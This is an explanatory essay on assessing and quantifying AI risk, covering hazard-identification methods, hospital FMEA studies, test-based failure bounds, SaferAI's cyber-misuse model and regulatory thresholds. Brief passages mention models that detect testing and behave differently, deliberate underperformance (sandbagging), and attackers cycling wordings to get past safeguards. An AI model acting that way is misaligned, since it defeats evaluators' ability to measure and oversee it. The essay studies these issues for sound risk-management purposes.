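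*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors examine four aspects of a system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life in which it could do harm. Each aspect is divided into narrower categories and then into individual hazards, which assessors have to supplement for their own system. The method doesn't require a flowchart or a statement of what the system should do, so it is easier to apply to a general-purpose model than methods that do.

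Three exercises help assessors find hazards before they cause harm. In the first, they suppose that one aspect of a system reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. For example, they might imagine a model's reasoning becoming much stronger and work out at what point it could manipulate people. In the second, they look separately for harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, which ordinary measures of accuracy don't reveal. In the third, assessors look for aspects that could cause more harm together than separately. An agent that plans well but overlooks side effects, for instance, could do more damage than one that plans badly.

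Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, so they aim to sample the possibilities widely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, calls their method robust and defensible, which is a judgement about its design. Testing whether the method helps assessors find more hazards would require giving the same AI system to several teams and comparing their lists.

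### Published lists, past incidents and open-ended testing

Researchers and companies have published taxonomies that sort known AI risks into categories, and a team can check its own list against them. Wisakanto and colleagues give an example from a catalogue of hackers' techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. An entry on phishing might lead assessors to ask whether their model could write deceptive messages tailored to each victim.

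A long list can look complete when it isn't, a danger Ziosi and colleagues also mention. It doesn't show which risks matter for a particular system either. "Misinformation" appears in many taxonomies, but the surgery would still have to work out that its misinformation problem was a polite automatic reply.

Incident databases record harm that has already happened. Two of the main ones are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Before an event can enter such a database, somebody has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system contributed to it, and think it worth reporting. A benefits system could wrongly turn down a claim without anyone doing any of these things, so that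 error is less likely to be recorded than a driverless car hitting a pedestrian.

A team can use a database of reported AI incidents to learn which kinds of harm have happened, but should not use the counts to decide which kind deserves more effort, because people report a larger share of some harms than of others. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 10 road crashes and 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits, and people report 9 of the crashes but only 10 of the refusals. A reader of the database might conclude that the two are about equally common, although refusals are 100 times as common. The database also won't include harms that have never occurred.

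Open-ended testing, such as red teaming, can find problems that nobody has listed. A failure that testers provoke is strong evidence of a problem, because they can show it to the developer, but finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that testers will usually fail to bring out a system's full capabilities, and warn that more capable models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Testers also tend to look for problems that match their own interests and skills, so a developer does better to give them a list from one of the structured methods as well as the freedom to ignore it.

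### Do two teams find the same hazards?

Two competent teams that use a reliable method on the same process should produce similar lists of possible failures. In 2009 Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber tested this in two English hospitals in the same organisation. Each hospital's team carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), each team identified about 50 possible failures, but only 17 were common to both. The teams also disagreed on the five most important failures, and one team's priority numbers added up to almost four times the other's.

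In their 2012 paper, Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' work with incidents that staff had reported over three years. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those 9 were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem with the two drugs and one that takes no special expertise to imagine. The incident reports were biased, but they included an important hazard that both teams had overlooked.

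*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. On the same day, five members of staff used SWIFT for two hours, and five others with similar jobs used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the service. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the FMEA group 72, and each group found less than half of what the other had found. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including the risk that a patient might not understand a new dose.

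The diagram covered only the work under the service's direct control, so both groups largely overlooked poor communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle handling, even though the service takes blood samples.

These were small studies, and the participants at the warfarin service had never used such methods. Experienced analysts with more time might agree more. But the hospital staff were analysing work they knew well, whereas an AI developer may be analysing a system that nobody has used yet, so its analysts seem unlikely to agree more than the hospital staff did. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with evidence from past incidents, which seems right but takes a lot of work. Westgard quotes an estimate that a single FMEA in healthcare takes an average of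 96 hours of staff time.

### Can anyone show that the list is complete?

The hospital studies support a serious objection to looking for hazards in advance, which is that no method can prove a list of hazards is complete. A developer could follow every step conscientiously and still miss the most important hazard.

The overlap between two lists can suggest how much is missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Potts and colleagues did the same with risks. The FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list, so it may have found about 37% of all the risks. Since it found 72, the total would be roughly 72 ÷ 0.37, or 195. A slightly refined formula gave 190. The two groups together listed only about 110 different risks, so both would have missed about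 80.

This calculation assumes that the groups searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But some hazards are hard for anyone to think of, and two groups using the same diagram tend to miss the same hazards, so the true total could well be higher. It could also be lower if the researchers failed to notice that some differently worded risks were the same. The figure of 190 is therefore rough, but it gives good reason to doubt that either list was nearly complete.

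The usual reply to the objection is that hazard identification is ongoing. Feakins and colleagues say it begins when developers first define a system and continues until they retire it. They criticise safety arguments for frontier AI that rely mainly on tests shortly before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. Touzet and colleagues also want developers to revise their risk models as test results and incident reports come in.

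An organisation needs to keep a record of hazards. Engineers use a hazard log, which lists each hazard and what the organisation is doing about it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend also recording the assumptions behind the analysis. For example, if the log at a doctor's surgery includes the assumption that a nurse is on duty from eight to six, a manager who later shortens those hours can see which hazards to examine again. The organisation should make the same check when it installs a new version of the AI system.

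Repeating the search for hazards works well when a hazard gives some warning before it does serious harm. If a patient complains on Monday that nobody answered an urgent message over the weekend, the surgery can change its automatic reply before anyone dies. Repetition works less well for harm that people don't notice, because nobody reports it and the list of hazards isn't corrected. It also gives little protection against harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens, so a developer also needs safeguards that don't depend on having foreseen the exact hazard, such as a dependable way to shut the system down.

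## How can the probability of an unprecedented harm be estimated?

Once a team has listed the hazards of an AI system, it has to judge how likely each one is to cause harm. The team can count cases if the harm happens often. For a harm that has never happened, it can test the system to see whether anything goes wrong, or break the harm into steps and estimate the probability of each step.

### What clean tests can show

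Suppose a developer puts 3,000 questions to a chatbot and gets no dangerous answers. The rate of dangerous answers could still be above zero, because 3,000 questions can easily miss a rare failure. If each question independently has a probability p of producing a failure, the probability of n clean answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest failure rate that still fits the tests reasonably well is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

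p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system passes a number of tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the developer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

To support a rate below one in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion clean tests, which would take 95 years at one test a second. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a similar limit for aircraft, requiring that failures which prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). No manufacturer can test a new aircraft for that long, so engineers have to analyse how its parts could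 fail.

Very low failure rates matter for chatbots too, because people use them so much. A chatbot that answers a billion medical questions a year could pass 3 million tests without a failure and still give about 1,000 dangerous answers a year.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the tests resemble real use. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch, which a factory can press much as its customers will, but they are less reasonable for AI. If the 3,000 questions are rewordings of 100 basic ones, the developer may have learned little more than 100 tests would show, which would put the bound closer to 3 in 100. Users will also raise subjects that the testers didn't think of, in other languages and in much longer conversations. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the old results don't apply exactly to it.

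Attackers are a bigger problem, because they don't choose their questions at random. Suppose 1 in 100,000 wordings of a forbidden request gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A developer who tries 3,000 wordings has a 97% chance of finding none that work. An attacker whose program tries 300,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that testers may also miss some of a model's abilities. One possible reason is that the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that missed abilities would make every estimate based on those tests too low at the same time. They expect this possibility to outweigh all the other uncertainties in a full calculation.

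Murray and colleagues mention that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the probability of such an attack. But by the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would support only a limit of 1 in 10 a year, and those years don't show what would happen once attackers had capable AI to help them.

### Breaking the harm into steps

An unprecedented harm may consist of steps that have happened before. Perhaps nobody has used AI agents to shut down all of a region's hospitals at once, but criminals steal passwords and encrypt files every day, so there is evidence about those steps.

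A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the event is that criminals encrypt a hospital's patient records. They must get into the network, reach the records, and encrypt them before the staff notice. They can get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password or by exploiting out-of-date software.

Where any one cause is enough, the analyst works out the probability that all of them fail and subtracts it from 1. Say that the password trick works 20% of the time and the software attack 10% of the time, independently of each other. The probability of getting in is then

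1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.28.

Where every step is necessary, the analyst multiplies. If intruders reach the records a quarter of the time, and those who reach them manage to encrypt them half of the time, the probability that an attempt succeeds is

0.28 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.035.

A hundred attempts a year on hospitals in the region would lead to an average of 3.5 successful ones.

An event tree, like the one for phishing described earlier, runs in the other direction, from an event to its possible consequences. We can suppose that a hospital's backups work four times out of five. The hospital loses a day if they work and turns ambulances away for weeks if they don't. The more serious outcome would therefore happen about 0.7 times a year. A bow-tie diagram has a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right.

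If AI-written messages doubled the success rate of the password trick to 40%, the probability of getting in would rise to 0.46, and successful attacks would rise by 64%, from 3.5 to about 5.8 a year. The total wouldn't double, because some of the attackers would have got in through the software anyway.

### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the steps before it. For a chain of n steps, the formula is

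P(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given". The last factor is the probability that the final step succeeds given that all the earlier ones have succeeded.

Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of the attackers are experts, who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half are beginners, who succeed 10% of the time. Averaged over all attackers, each step succeeds 50% of the time. An analyst who treats the steps as independent will calculate 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But experts complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and beginners 0.1% of the time, so the true average is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

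The chain formula avoids the mistake. Half of all attackers pass the first step, and 90% of those who pass are experts. The second step therefore succeeds 82% of the time among the attackers who reach it, and the third 89% of the time. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.82 and 0.89 gives an overall success probability of 36.5%.

Analysts use Bayesian networks to represent such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an event or condition, and arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend on it. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In this example, the attacker's skill would be a node with arrows to all three steps. An analyst can also reason backwards from evidence. When a defender sees that an intruder has passed the first step, the probability that the intruder is an expert rises from 50% to 90%.

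### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method that combines these tools, along with a trial of it on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI could add to the damage from nine kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues call each of the nine a risk model. Here, each is a risk scenario with estimates, and the nine together make up one risk model.

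Murray and colleagues built each scenario from an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their starting lists allowed 560 combinations. They dropped those that were implausible, rare in the past, unlikely to benefit from AI or too similar to others, and revised the shortlist several times with four cybersecurity experts. This selection process favours attacks that resemble past ones. The researchers accept that it could miss entirely new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking driverless cars, but they think those account for a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

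In each scenario, the expected damage is the product of four factors:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds depends in turn on a chain of steps. The researchers took these steps from MITRE's catalogue of hackers' techniques, which groups the techniques under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. They included a step only if failing at it would stop the attack.

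When an estimate multiplies several factors, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the total. For example, 100 criminal groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the success rate by 50% (to 3%) and the damage per success by 10%, the total would rise to about $119 million.

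Murray and colleagues count damage in dollars for simplicity, although they note that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. Using their results to estimate harm to people would require further information, such as the probability that a hospital loses power and a patient dies.

The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They used past cases and figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To test the process, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer. Experts who see a finished estimate may also stay closer to it than if they had started from nothing.

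### From test scores to probabilities

To connect these factors with what AI models can do, Murray and colleagues then considered about two dozen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

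The researchers picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. They then asked experts about each factor in a scenario. For example, if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to get through this step? Once experts have answered for all five tasks, anyone can estimate the risk from a new model by looking up its benchmark scores.

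This assumes that skill at solving puzzles or exploiting software flaws is a good guide to the rest of an attack. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, so the phishing estimates had to be extrapolated from other kinds of tasks. Assuming "full access" is also pessimistic, because it leaves out the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that determined attackers could get around most safeguards at the time, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

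The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, compare their reasons, and then revise their estimates. For each factor and each level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and afterwards made a second set of estimates separately.

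This was so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money.) That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to make the estimates. It gave the model five prompts, each describing an imaginary cybersecurity expert with a different background, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

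### Carrying the uncertainty through

The final step was a Monte Carlo simulation, a calculation that a computer repeats many times with randomly drawn inputs. The researchers turned each expert's range for each factor into a probability curve. In each repetition, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. The result was a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

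Drawing all the values from one expert at a time keeps each expert's forecast intact. Suppose one expert expects a criminal group to make 10 attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time, or 0.1 successful attacks a year. Another expects 100 attempts and a 10% success rate, or 10 successful attacks. The average of the two forecasts is about 5. If the researchers averaged the inputs first, they would get 55 attempts with a 5.5% success rate, or about 3 successful attacks, which is far from either expert's forecast.

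The shape of the curve matters as well. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a curve whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the most likely number of attackers is 10 but it could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If the most likely number is still 10 but the range is only 5 to 15, the average is 10.

### What came out

Murray and colleagues calculated the damage for two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The second was an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the direction of the results for the first level, compared with a world without useful AI.

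| Attacker | Attack and target | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur | Phishing, then redirecting a payment from a small company or bank | Largest increase |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money | Increase |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| A criminal group | Flooding a bank's or retailer's website until it stops working | Increase |
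| A criminal group | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Increase |
| A criminal group | Ransomware against a large company | Decrease |
| A leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Increase |
| A leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Increase |
| A top state agency | Espionage against government or defence | Decrease |

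The estimates were significantly higher again for the AI that could solve every task. No single factor explained the increases across the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. The researchers paired the two ransomware scenarios to see whether AI would let the same criminals attack bigger companies, and they found no clear sign that it would. They found some sign of a similar effect for sabotage, where better AI brought in more attackers against large electricity companies than against small ones.

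The two decreases are odd, since an attacker can always choose not to use AI. The language model's written reasons mentioned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop came from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the no-AI estimates. As the example of 23.5 and 10 shows, this lowers the average even when the best guess doesn't change. The decreases therefore seem to come more from the estimating procedure than from any real effect of AI on espionage.

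Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they present as a starting point for criticism. AI has also improved a lot since October 2025, so the first set of results is out of date.

### How good is expert judgement?

Researchers cannot check whether these estimates are accurate, because no data directly link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks. They can still check how closely the people and programs making the estimates agree, and whether their answers are logically consistent.

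The nine human experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. They disagreed more about quantities when the AI in question was more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

An expert who disagrees with most of the others has some reason to be less certain. To see whether the experts allowed for this, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of that expert's best guesses from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the others, and some hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI estimate and gave a figure a third as large. Another gave the same answer for one factor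 at every level of AI ability.

On the ransomware scenario that the human experts had covered, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Since the factors are multiplied together, estimates that are 70% lower for just two of them make the total about one-eleventh as large. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

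This is a serious problem for the whole study because eight of its nine scenarios rest on the language model's estimates. If human experts would have exceeded the model by as much on those eight, the published figures are much lower than experts would have given. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be systematically too low. However, the human experts' estimates could be the wrong ones.

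The five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with different instructions. For some factors, their estimates implied that an AI able to solve a hard task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks. That shouldn't happen, since the prompt specified that the more capable AI could also solve the easier tasks. In separate tests, Murray and colleagues found that the language model's estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, which suggests that the choice of human experts also matters.

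The calculation would have gaps even with perfect answers to these questions. It treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the probability of success, although an easier crime will probably attract more criminals. It leaves out most of what defenders might do in response. It also handles rare disasters badly. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will answer $100,000. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating extreme losses separately, and note that some decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount.

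### Updating an estimate as evidence arrives

An estimate made before release should change once people start using the system. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI medical assistant is drawing on an unreliable source. Half of its answers will sound unusually confident if it is, compared with 4% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one confident answer raises the probability of an unreliable source from 1% to 11%. If the answers are independent, a second raises it to 61% and a third to 95%.

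Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that would make such updates continuously. It would monitor an AI system's inputs and outputs without access to its inner workings, and keep separate ratings of the risk from the system's data, its hardware, and the model. In each cycle, the program would predict the system's next response, measure how surprising the actual response is, revise the three ratings, and change the system's settings if a rating is too high.

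Their worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The program expects a cautious answer with a probability of 96% and a confident answer without sources with a probability of 4%. A clinician asks about taking two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review or monitoring is needed. Banerjee and Raju measure surprise as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is

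−ln(0.04) = 3.22.

This is above their threshold of 2.5, so the program flags the answer for investigation.

The program then revises its estimates of three hidden variables, one for each source of risk. Each estimate is a bell curve, and the rating is the share of the curve above zero. For the data, the curve is centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Zero is two standard deviations below the centre, so the rating is 0.977. The hardware and model ratings are only 0.011 and 0.036. Because the data rating exceeds its limit of 0.3, the program disables a questionable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will then fall to about 0.02.

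The program needs no medical knowledge to do this, which would make it easier to use in many fields. But a rating of 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable is above zero, not the probability that a patient will come to harm. Somebody would still have to work out how that variable relates to injuries. Banerjee and Raju also point out that surprising answers can be harmless, and that an answer can be harmful without being surprising. If an assistant has always given the same wrong dose, for example, that dose will fit the pattern the program has learned.

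The example's numbers are invented, and Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems. They prove mathematically that it can keep risk within set limits, but only under certain assumptions, including that the changes it makes work. These assumptions would need checking for each system. CENTRY would learn to connect behaviour with its causes partly from experiments and past incidents. A harm that has never happened has no past incidents, so the approach looks better suited to detecting that a system has become riskier than to estimating the probability of a first catastrophe.

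### Do the numbers give false precision?

A figure such as "$119 million a year" looks like a measurement, even when it is based on the opinions of nine people or the output of a language model. Readers tend to remember the figure and forget the range around it. A company that wants to release a product could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the total falls below its limit. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid some of the false precision by asking assessors to choose between bands of probability that span orders of magnitude.

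Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates are easier to correct than verbal ones. Both depend on opinion, but a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is so vague that almost nothing could prove it wrong. If researchers use a scenario to predict a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise at all, they know to look for a mistake. Published numbers also let experts find the exact step on which they disagree.

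One of SaferAI's scenarios already implies a prediction of this kind, that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminal groups will each carry out many more ransomware attacks that steal data as well as encrypting it. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. They also hope to record predictions before experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI. They admit that real-world trends will be hard to interpret, because AI models keep improving and the attacks are changing too.

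Checking estimates against observation seems to work well for the individual steps but poorly for the total, at least when the harm is a rare catastrophe. If an analyst puts the probability of a catastrophe at below 1 in 10,000 a year, it would take about 30,000 years without one to confirm that with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Researchers could find out within months how often employees fall for AI-written messages, or how often a hospital's backups fail. Outsiders can't test a total published on its own, but if a developer publishes every step, with its range and the evidence behind it, they can replace the worst guesses with measurements.

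## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who benefits as well as on how likely the harm is. A patient may accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an operation that will probably save their life. People who live near a chemical plant may object to the same chance of dying in an accident there, because they get little in return. Deciding how much risk is acceptable therefore partly means deciding what risks some people may impose on others, and older industries have done this in several ways.

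### One in a billion flight hours

As mentioned earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits catastrophic failures of an airliner to about one per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document, sets out this figure along with looser limits for milder failures:

| Severity of the failure | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
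|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the limit was calculated. Faults in aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target was fewer than one. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing the target equally among them gives one in a billion for each.

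The difference is large over the life of a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. A single kind of failure that just meets the limit would happen 0.09 times on average, so probably never. A hundred such kinds of failure would together cause about nine accidents.

The FAA doesn't rely on the numerical limit alone. With narrow exceptions, it also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however reliable the manufacturer believes the part to be. A calculation showing that a design meets the limit is evidence of safety, but it may not be enough because the analysis is uncertain.

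### "As low as reasonably practicable"

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels instead of one limit. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) gives these figures for accidents that expose people to radiation:

| Risk from accidents at a nuclear site | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
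| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

ONR considers a risk above the upper level unacceptable unless the circumstances are exceptional. Below the lower level, it considers the risk broadly acceptable and normally does not press for improvements. Most nuclear activities fall in between, where ONR calls the risk "tolerable". It means that people are willing to live with the risk in return for some benefit, provided the operator keeps it under review and reduces it further when it can.

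British law requires nuclear operators to reduce every risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Neither the courts nor the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a formula for "grossly". For high risks, ONR's starting point is a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

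Suppose a new valve costs £3 million and would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 20 years, or 0.2 deaths in all. If the analyst values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £400,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject the valve. With a factor of 10, the operator has to spend up to 10 times the benefit, or £4 million, so it has to fit the valve.

Under ALARP, an operator cannot stop reducing risk just because it has met a numerical limit. The duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable applies even below the lower level, and most of the levels are only guidance for ONR's inspectors. An AI developer under the same duty would have to add a cheap and effective safeguard to a chatbot even if the chatbot already met its limit.

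The nuclear figures themselves would be harder to transfer to AI. They limit the risk to individuals near a particular site, who number perhaps in the thousands. If a chatbot had a billion users and exposed each to a 1 in a million risk of death a year, about 1,000 people would die every year, even though nobody's risk exceeded ONR's lower level. The separate limit for large accidents wouldn't help either, because the deaths would happen one at a time.

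ONR also doesn't apply this framework to security. It considers numerical estimates unsuitable for an "intelligent adversary" who plans an attack, so it judges such threats qualitatively. Many of the most serious risks from frontier AI involve deliberate misuse, so the nuclear industry offers no tested numerical limit for them.

### At least as safe as before

Another approach is to compare a new system with existing ones instead of choosing a numerical limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to carry no more risk than the best existing ones. Because "globally" means overall, a new railway signalling system could be slightly worse in fog if it were sufficiently better in other conditions.

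GAMAB works well when the new system does a familiar job and there are records of how safely the old one did it. For example, a city could compare driverless buses with the buses they replace. But no single earlier system offers a fair comparison for a general-purpose model that can write software, give medical advice and help plan a laboratory experiment. The principle also assumes that the existing risk was acceptable, which people injured by the old buses might dispute.

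### Three ways to combine probability and severity

All these rules depend on some way of weighing how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, distinguish three. The most familiar is expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds up the results:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E),

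where P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. A regulator that puts severity first begins by asking how bad each event would be, and estimates probabilities only for those above a certain severity. A regulator that puts probability first begins with how likely each event is, and sets aside the improbable ones.

The three approaches can disagree completely. Here are three events with invented figures:

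| Event | Probability in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives bad medical advice | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| An AI system mismanages a power grid in a heatwave | 0.5% | 400 | 2 |
| Terrorists use an AI model to make a biological weapon | 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.5 |

If the regulator accepts up to one expected death a year from each event, it will act to reduce the risks from the medical advice and the power grid but accept the risk from the biological weapon. Adding the three risks together doesn't make the weapon stand out much more, since it accounts for only 12% of the total.

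A severity-first regulator might consider only events that could kill at least 1,000 people and reject any with a yearly probability above one in a million, so it would act only on the weapon. A probability-first regulator might consider only events with a yearly probability of at least 1% and reject any that could kill someone, which would lead it to act only on the medical advice.

There is a reasonable case for judging risks by expected harm, because the medical advice kills more people on average than the weapon, and a regulator that ignored it would let preventable deaths continue every year. But the weapon's expected deaths depend heavily on its probability, which is the least certain figure in the table. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, expected deaths from the weapon rise from 0.5 to 5, more than from the other two events combined. A society may also be able to absorb two deaths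 a year for a very long time but not recover from 50,000 at once.

A severity-first approach seems the better starting point when a catastrophe is possible, as long as someone then looks at the smaller harms too. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to combine the approaches. They also argue that the European Union's AI Act implies a severity-first approach, although the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. Aviation engineers similarly classify how severe a failure would be, then look up the probability they may allow.

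Putting severity first also makes it easier to include interference with rights. Multiplying probability by severity requires a number for the severity of every harm, and it is hard to say how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death. Courts sometimes put a price on an interference, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad. Gasiola and colleagues instead propose ranking interferences from less to more serious. A ranking is enough to decide which risks to examine first, but not to calculate an expected harm.

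### The risk matrix and its flaw

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one axis and bands of severity on the other. The cell an event falls in determines its rating. This lets a board of directors see 30 risks at a glance, and nobody has to defend an exact probability.

The bands discard information, however, and this can reverse the order of two risks. Take the simplest possible matrix, in which both scales run from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5:

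| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability 0.5 or above** | Medium | High |
| **Probability below 0.5** | Low | Medium |

An event with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 gets a low rating, while one with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating. But the first event's expected harm is 0.2025 (0.45 × 0.45), more than twice the second's 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1).

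Using more bands reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With five equal bands on each scale, numbered 1 to 5, a common practice is to multiply the two band numbers. An event at 0.39 on both scales scores 2 × 2 = 4, and an event at 0.81 on one scale and 0.1 on the other scores 5 × 1 = 5. The first event gets the lower score even though its expected harm is nearly twice as high.
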